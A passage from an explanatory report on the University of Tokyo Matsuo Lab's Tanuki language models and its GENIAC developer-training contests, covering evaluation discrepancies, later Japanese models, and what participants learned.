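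People can also give style too much credit. In the blog post *【これがゲームチェンジャーか!】松尾研のTanuki-8BとTanuki-8x8Bを試す*, an early user asked Tanuki to translate two English paragraphs about Japanese food. The smaller model left out the second paragraph. A compressed copy of the larger one added two paragraphs that were not in the original, mentioning sushi and tempura, yet the user called the result perfect and perhaps more careful than ChatGPT's.

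Raters who have to check facts probably judge differently. In *日本語を対象としたLLMの大規模人手評価* (Inoue, Ando and colleagues, 2025), 53 people scored answers from ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Calm3-22B but not Tanuki, and had to verify claims with search engines or books. Their overall scores correlated much more strongly with accuracy (0.85) than with fluency (0.58).

Familiarity may also have raised Tanuki's rating, since team members might have recognised its phrasing or asked the kinds of question they had trained it on. But this explains little of GPT-3.5 Turbo's low rating. GPT-3.5 Turbo won 17% of its matches overall, and with random pairing, only about a sixth of them were against a Tanuki model.

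The team used a language model to judge answers for DPO, and another language model graded the finished Tanuki on Japanese MT-Bench. If both models favored qualities that people don't value, Tanuki's test score would be too high. People would then have liked Tanuki less than the test suggested, but they liked it more. Using language models for both steps may have raised the score, but it cannot explain this difference unless the human raters favored the same qualities as the models.

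Inoue and colleagues cite research showing that when a model compares two answers, swapping their order can greatly change its verdict. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), which describes a translation test, also lists this as a known fault. This order effect could have affected the choice of Tanuki's training pairs, but not the Japanese MT-Bench scores, because the grader marks one answer at a time.

Style and the choice of questions together seem the most likely explanation. Half of Japanese MT-Bench covers coding, maths, reasoning and extracting information, where an awkward but correct answer can earn full marks. Raters in the blind test, however, could ask whatever they liked. Human raters and automated graders do not always disagree this much. In *LLM-jp Chatbot Arena*, Kiyomaru, Sugiyama and colleagues collected 1,498 votes on ten later models and found a strong correlation with automated grading.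 In their test, multilingual models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3 beat Japanese ones.

### Later Japanese models

Other Japanese models soon overtook Tanuki. The slides from May 2025 include a second table of Japanese MT-Bench scores, apparently from a March press release by the GENIAC developer Stockmark. Tanuki-8x8B scored 7.23, below a mixture-of-experts model from Rakuten (7.3), a newer Swallow-70B (7.95) and Stockmark's own 100-billion-parameter model (8.0), but above LLM-jp's 172-billion-parameter model (6.53). Calm3-22B, which scored lower than Tanuki-8x8B in the first table, scored higher in this one, at 7.4.

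In April 2026, NII announced two LLM-jp-4 models in *Release of New Japanese LLMs*. The smaller scored 7.54 on Japanese MT-Bench and the larger 7.82. These scores are not strictly comparable with Tanuki-8x8B's 7.1 because NII used GPT-5.4 as the grader. GPT-4o scored 7.29 with that grader, compared with 8.6 in the Tanuki table.

Both sets of results include GPT-4o, so they can be roughly compared. Tanuki-8x8B was 1.5 points behind GPT-4o in 2024, while NII's smaller model was 0.25 points ahead of it in 2026. The real improvement is therefore probably much larger than the difference in raw scores. NII's smaller model has 8.6 billion parameters, not many more than Tanuki-8B, but NII trained it on about nine times as many tokens. LLM-jp has since released a 4.1 series.

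Weights & Biases, the company that runs the Nejumi leaderboard, made a fourth version because existing tests had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models. *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard 4* includes tests of coding, abstract reasoning and the use of software functions.

### Use outside the project

There are only a few signs that outsiders used Tanuki. The smaller model's Hugging Face page, weblab-GENIAC's *Tanuki-8B-dpo-v1.0*, had 41 likes about eight months after the upload. Likes are a poor measure of downloads, since most people who download a model never leave one. A volunteer group also converted the model for Apple computers, and the page for that version, MLX Community's *Tanuki-8B-dpo-v1.0-8bit*, had one like.

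At least one outside research project has fine-tuned Tanuki-8B. *Adapting Methods for Domain-Specific Japanese Small LMs* (2026) trained it and other small models on the same 4,000 examples from a technical field, then tested them on 100 questions. Tanuki-8B averaged 2.62, behind Swallow-8B at 2.82 and ELYZA-JP-8B at 2.70. It answered 65% of the questions perfectly, compared with 84% for Swallow-8B.

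Practical difficulties probably held back wider use. Because Tanuki-8x8B has a slightly unusual router, users needed modified versions of some standard tools for running and compressing models, and the early user who tested its translations struggled to find a combination that worked. Even the simpler Tanuki-8B caused trouble for the researchers who fine-tuned it, because its tokeniser was incompatible with the standard tools for converting models to GGUF, a common format for running them on home computers.

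## What the project did to train AI developers

The organisers wanted the 2024 project to build up Japan's expertise in language models by training its participants and publishing their work. NEDO also planned to put the results to practical use, partly by supporting start-ups.

Only about 200 people could train by joining a team, but any programmer who reads Japanese could learn from the published material. The 2025 conference paper by Nishizawa and colleagues is some evidence that the teams included people from outside academic AI. Only five of its twelve authors list the University of Tokyo as their affiliation, and the lead author, who presented it, works for Panasonic. Working engineers therefore took part, and some could explain the whole training process afterwards, though it is unclear how much of it they knew before the project.

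The lab has since reused the format twice. The figures for 2025 and the plans for 2026 come from NEDO's *GENIAC-PRIZE テーマ2人材育成説明会* (2026), the slides for a June briefing for applicants.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 200 | 358 | about 340 |
| Teams at the start | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Teams in the final stage | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Task | Train a Japanese model from scratch | Raise a model's score on a very hard exam | Write robot-control code with a language model |
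| Open to | Course graduates and volunteers | Students and working adults | Students aged 12 to 29 with Japanese nationality |
| Funding | GENIAC computing subsidy | NEDO's medical language model project | GENIAC-PRIZE |

### The 2025 contest

The 358 participants were aged 16 to 70 and included students, researchers, company employees and civil servants. NEDO reports that younger people were especially active. The top three of the 12 teams advanced to a final, where they had more computing power. NEDO's briefing does not name these teams or give their scores.

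This time, teams could start from an existing model. A member of the team Neko ("cat") described its work in *【松尾研LLMコンペ】HLEスコア向上のための高難易度数学データ合成パイプライン構築録* (2025). The team chose Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tried to raise its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely difficult questions from many academic fields. The organisers' list of approved models limited which other model the team could use to write training data.

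NEDO puts the first round's computing at 36 H100s, Nvidia processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but it almost certainly means 36 servers. The finalists went from three servers each to eight, and three servers for each of the 12 teams makes 36. Three processors per team would also have been too few for Neko's model, which takes up about 470 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Three H100s hold only 240. Servers of this kind usually have eight processors, so each team probably had 24 processors at first, and each finalist later had 64.

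NEDO says the teams had this computing power for about two and a half months, but the Neko member says about 30 days. The shorter figure may cover only Neko's own time on the servers.

The lab published all 12 first-round models and three more from the final, along with the teams' Slack discussions and task records. By 17 June 2026 it had also published 11 videos and 81 articles, or fewer than one article for every four participants. All three finalists released their code from the final, but only nine of the 12 teams released code from the first round. In 2024, the lab had released code from every team.

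### How one team made its training data

The Neko member's job was to produce difficult maths problems with worked solutions for supervised fine-tuning. The team chose maths because it is the largest subject in the exam. They did not want to rely on public datasets alone, partly because Qwen's developers might already have trained the model on them.

The team used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, for every step. DeepSeek-R1 was free to use within limits, and it was the only approved model that scored higher on the exam than Qwen3-235B. The process went as follows:

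1. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote 1,177 olympiad problems to make them harder, which gave 1,148 usable problems.
2. It tried to solve each one, looked for errors in its answer and corrected them. The team accepted an answer only after it had passed three checks in a row. This left 518 problems.
3. It wrote out the reasoning for each problem and then edited the result. Only 21 problems passed the final quality check.

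The team had hoped to answer 1,000 problems but fell short, partly because of a badly designed prompt. In more than 100 cases, the editing step produced a review of the draft instead of a solution to the problem. The writer regretted not reading the reasoning closely in the first few tests, since doing so would have revealed the mistake. The process was also slow. Each answer took 15 to 30 minutes, so 1,000 would have taken at least 250 hours.

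The team ran out of time to test whether the 21 problems improved a model, and it narrowly missed the final. The account is still better evidence of learning than a high score would be, because a team's score shows little about what any one member can do. Its writer could explain what went wrong and how to fix it, for example by putting good sample solutions in the prompt and using a different model to check the answers. But the account covers only data, which is one part of building a model.

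### The medical models

The lab published the contest's models under weblab-GENIAC, the same account as Tanuki, but the money came from a NEDO project on the safety of Japanese medical language models. Under METI's plan for that project, the Cabinet Office sends the funds through METI to NEDO, which pays the contractors. In its call for proposals, NEDO budgeted about 5 billion yen for the 2025 financial year and required the contractors to build several models, some from scratch and some by training open models further, and to compare their safety.

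A contest where 12 teams try different methods fits that requirement well. NEDO describes the contest as part of the project's work on foundation models, although the teams trained on general rather than medical data.

The project announced its results on 28 May 2026. RIKEN iTHEMS's *Development and Safety Validation of a High-Performance Japanese Medical LLM* reports that ten institutions collaborated and that the best score was 90.8% on questions based on exams for specialist doctors. The University of Tokyo adds that the model could look up documents when it achieved this score, and that a leading commercial model scored 91.4%.

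Probably none of the contest's models went into this result. The university lists four medical models, which the lab made by further training the open models GLM-4.7, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Qwen3-235B. Neko had also used Qwen3-235B, but that model is well known, and the lab could easily have chosen it without the contest. The university's release does not mention the contest, and in an earlier release the University of Tokyo presented the NEDO project as a continuation of the lab's previous medical work. According to a summary on the website of ABCI, a public AI supercomputer, a team at the Institute of Science Tokyo used ABCI to build other models for the project. The contest may still have taught the lab's staff useful things about training models of this size.

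The lab also released AscleLM-1-10B, a medical model it trained from scratch. The model is about the size the 2024 teams aimed for, and the university presents it as a source of know-how for future Japanese models.

### The 2026 student contest

The latest contest is on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. It is part of GENIAC-PRIZE, the series of prize contests run by METI and NEDO, and the lab provides technical support. In its notice of 29 May, NEDO (2026) says the contest aims to find and train talented people and strengthen Japan's supply of AI developers.

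NEDO's briefing cites a projected shortage of 3.39 million people in this field by 2040, a figure that presumably includes many who will use such systems rather than build them. Training about 340 students will do almost nothing directly to reduce the shortage. Any larger effect would have to come from what those students publish or teach others.

In the contest, teams use a language model to write programs that control a simulated robot. In one task, the robot must open a drawer, pick up a bowl and put it inside. The model receives this instruction and information about the scene, then writes code that calls ready-made functions for seeing and moving. A simulator runs the code, and the model can use the result to correct its mistakes. NEDO plans to score the teams on three existing sets of tasks, which range from stacking cubes to long household chores, and to have the finalists demonstrate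 their work on real robots.

Teams can improve the prompts, the functions or the model itself. They can train the model by fine-tuning it on code that worked, or by reinforcement learning that rewards success in the simulator. Unlike in 2024, the organisers choose the base models and the teams will not pretrain their own, so the contest covers a smaller part of model-building. NEDO chose the task because beginners who have studied language models can attempt it.

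NEDO scheduled the first round for November and December 2026 and the final for January to March 2027. Each team gets four Nvidia B300 processors in the first round and 12 in the final. The contest offers computing worth up to 400 million yen and about 30 million yen in prizes, with results due in late March, according to NEDO's flyer *GENIAC-PRIZE 2026* (2026).

Companies can also set optional tasks for individual students. Under the rules for these tasks, *GENIAC-PRIZE 2026 テーマ２：人材育成 自由参加課題応募要件（事業者）* (2026), NEDO asks each company to take at least ten students, usually for between a day and a week. NEDO plans to offer finalists company internships, so this contest may leave a clearer record of what participants do next.

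The limits on age, student status and nationality exclude many earlier participants. A Panasonic or Denso employee can enter only if they are also a student within the age limit, and foreign students at Japanese universities cannot enter. In 2026 the lab offered working adults an alternative, a robotics contest for individuals that it organised with the AI Robot Association. The contest had no age limit but required more prior knowledge.

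Matsuo is one of two judges named in NEDO's notice. A judge must withdraw from judging any applicant with whom they have a conflict of interest, and that applicant's team. Conflicts include close family ties, joint research, and belonging to the same company or the same university department or laboratory. Matsuo would therefore have to withdraw from judging any team that included a student from his department.

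The rule does not list having taught an applicant as a conflict, although completing the lab's language model course is one of the main ways to qualify. NEDO can choose to treat other relationships as conflicts. Any bias would matter more in the final, where the judges consider presentations, than in the first round, which ranks teams by how well their models perform.

### Learning outside the contests

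Most people who learn from the lab never join a contest team. Its online language model community had about 12,000 members in June 2026, mostly students, and is generally free to join. The community holds a reading group on research papers every Tuesday. NEDO counts 14,215 attendances over about 90 sessions, or roughly 160 per session, with repeat attendees counted each time. *Paper & Hacks*, the lab's log of the sessions, includes a talk by Chihiro Nitta, who had won the contest at the end of the lab's 2024 language model course.

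The community also runs LLMATCH, a program in which the lab's researchers help students turn their own ideas into research projects. It had accepted 118 people by June 2026. In its second season, 39 students worked for about six months from April 2025, and seven presented their results at the final event, according to the Matsuo Lab.

One of the seven, Kentaro Ishida, used a language model to find hospital patients whose cancers had to go on a register. The model selected 210 of 606 inpatients, including everyone who belonged on the register, so staff would have had to check about a third as many patients.

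By October 2025 the lab had taken on five participants in LLMATCH, a mentoring scheme, as interns, and other participants had presented work at international conferences. The internships are the closest thing to evidence about whether the training led to jobs, but they were at the lab itself. Because they came through the mentoring scheme, they also don't show what the contests achieved.

### How much participants learned

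Few people can afford to train a large model. If the 2026 contest provides the full 400 million yen of computing to 340 students, that is about 1.2 million yen each. Some skills are also hard to practise without this computing, such as handling faults in how servers exchange data, which appear only when someone trains a model across several servers.

A separate NII contest provides some evidence that access to computing affects results. Teams adapted an LLM-jp model to school-level maths, and in one part of the contest NII offered computing to teams that wanted it. The top three maths teams all used the supplied computing, and the best scored 92.3%, according to NII's summary on the ABCI website. However, the teams that asked for computing may already have been more ambitious, and the scores measure their models rather than what the members learned.

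The same problem affects the Tokyo contests. People who volunteer for months of unpaid technical work are likely to be keen and fairly skilled already, so any good work they do afterwards may be partly due to the ability and interest they had before joining.

Large teams make it harder still to know what each person learned. The 2025 teams had about 30 members each, and a few of them could have done most of the work. NEDO seems to have anticipated this in its rules for 2026. It can deny members who contribute very little prize money and a place in the final. A leader receives three times as much prize money as each other member, so in a team of 20 the leader would get about 14% of the total and the others less than 5% each. Members must commit at least ten hours a week and need permission to leave.

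The 2026 teams are also smaller. NEDO suggests dividing each team into groups for data, training methods and evaluation, with a sub-leader and five members in each group. This gives everyone a role, but someone in the data group could finish the contest without training a model.

NEDO's summary of the 2024 project and its briefing on the 2025 contest give no completion rates, before-and-after skill tests, participant surveys or records of later jobs. NEDO mentioned start-ups in its plans for 2024, but its summary names none that came out of the project. METI quotes a GENIAC participant, Kinoshita, who felt that more people in Japan were developing and applying language models, but this is one person's impression of the industry, not of the lab's project.

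The 2026 contest could produce better evidence. NEDO planned to rank applicants by their results on maths and reasoning tasks if too many qualified. Those just above and just below the cutoff would be about equally able, so comparing their skills and jobs a few years later would give a reasonable estimate of what the contest added. Allowances for age, experience and region would make the comparison less exact, and NEDO's notice includes no plan for one.
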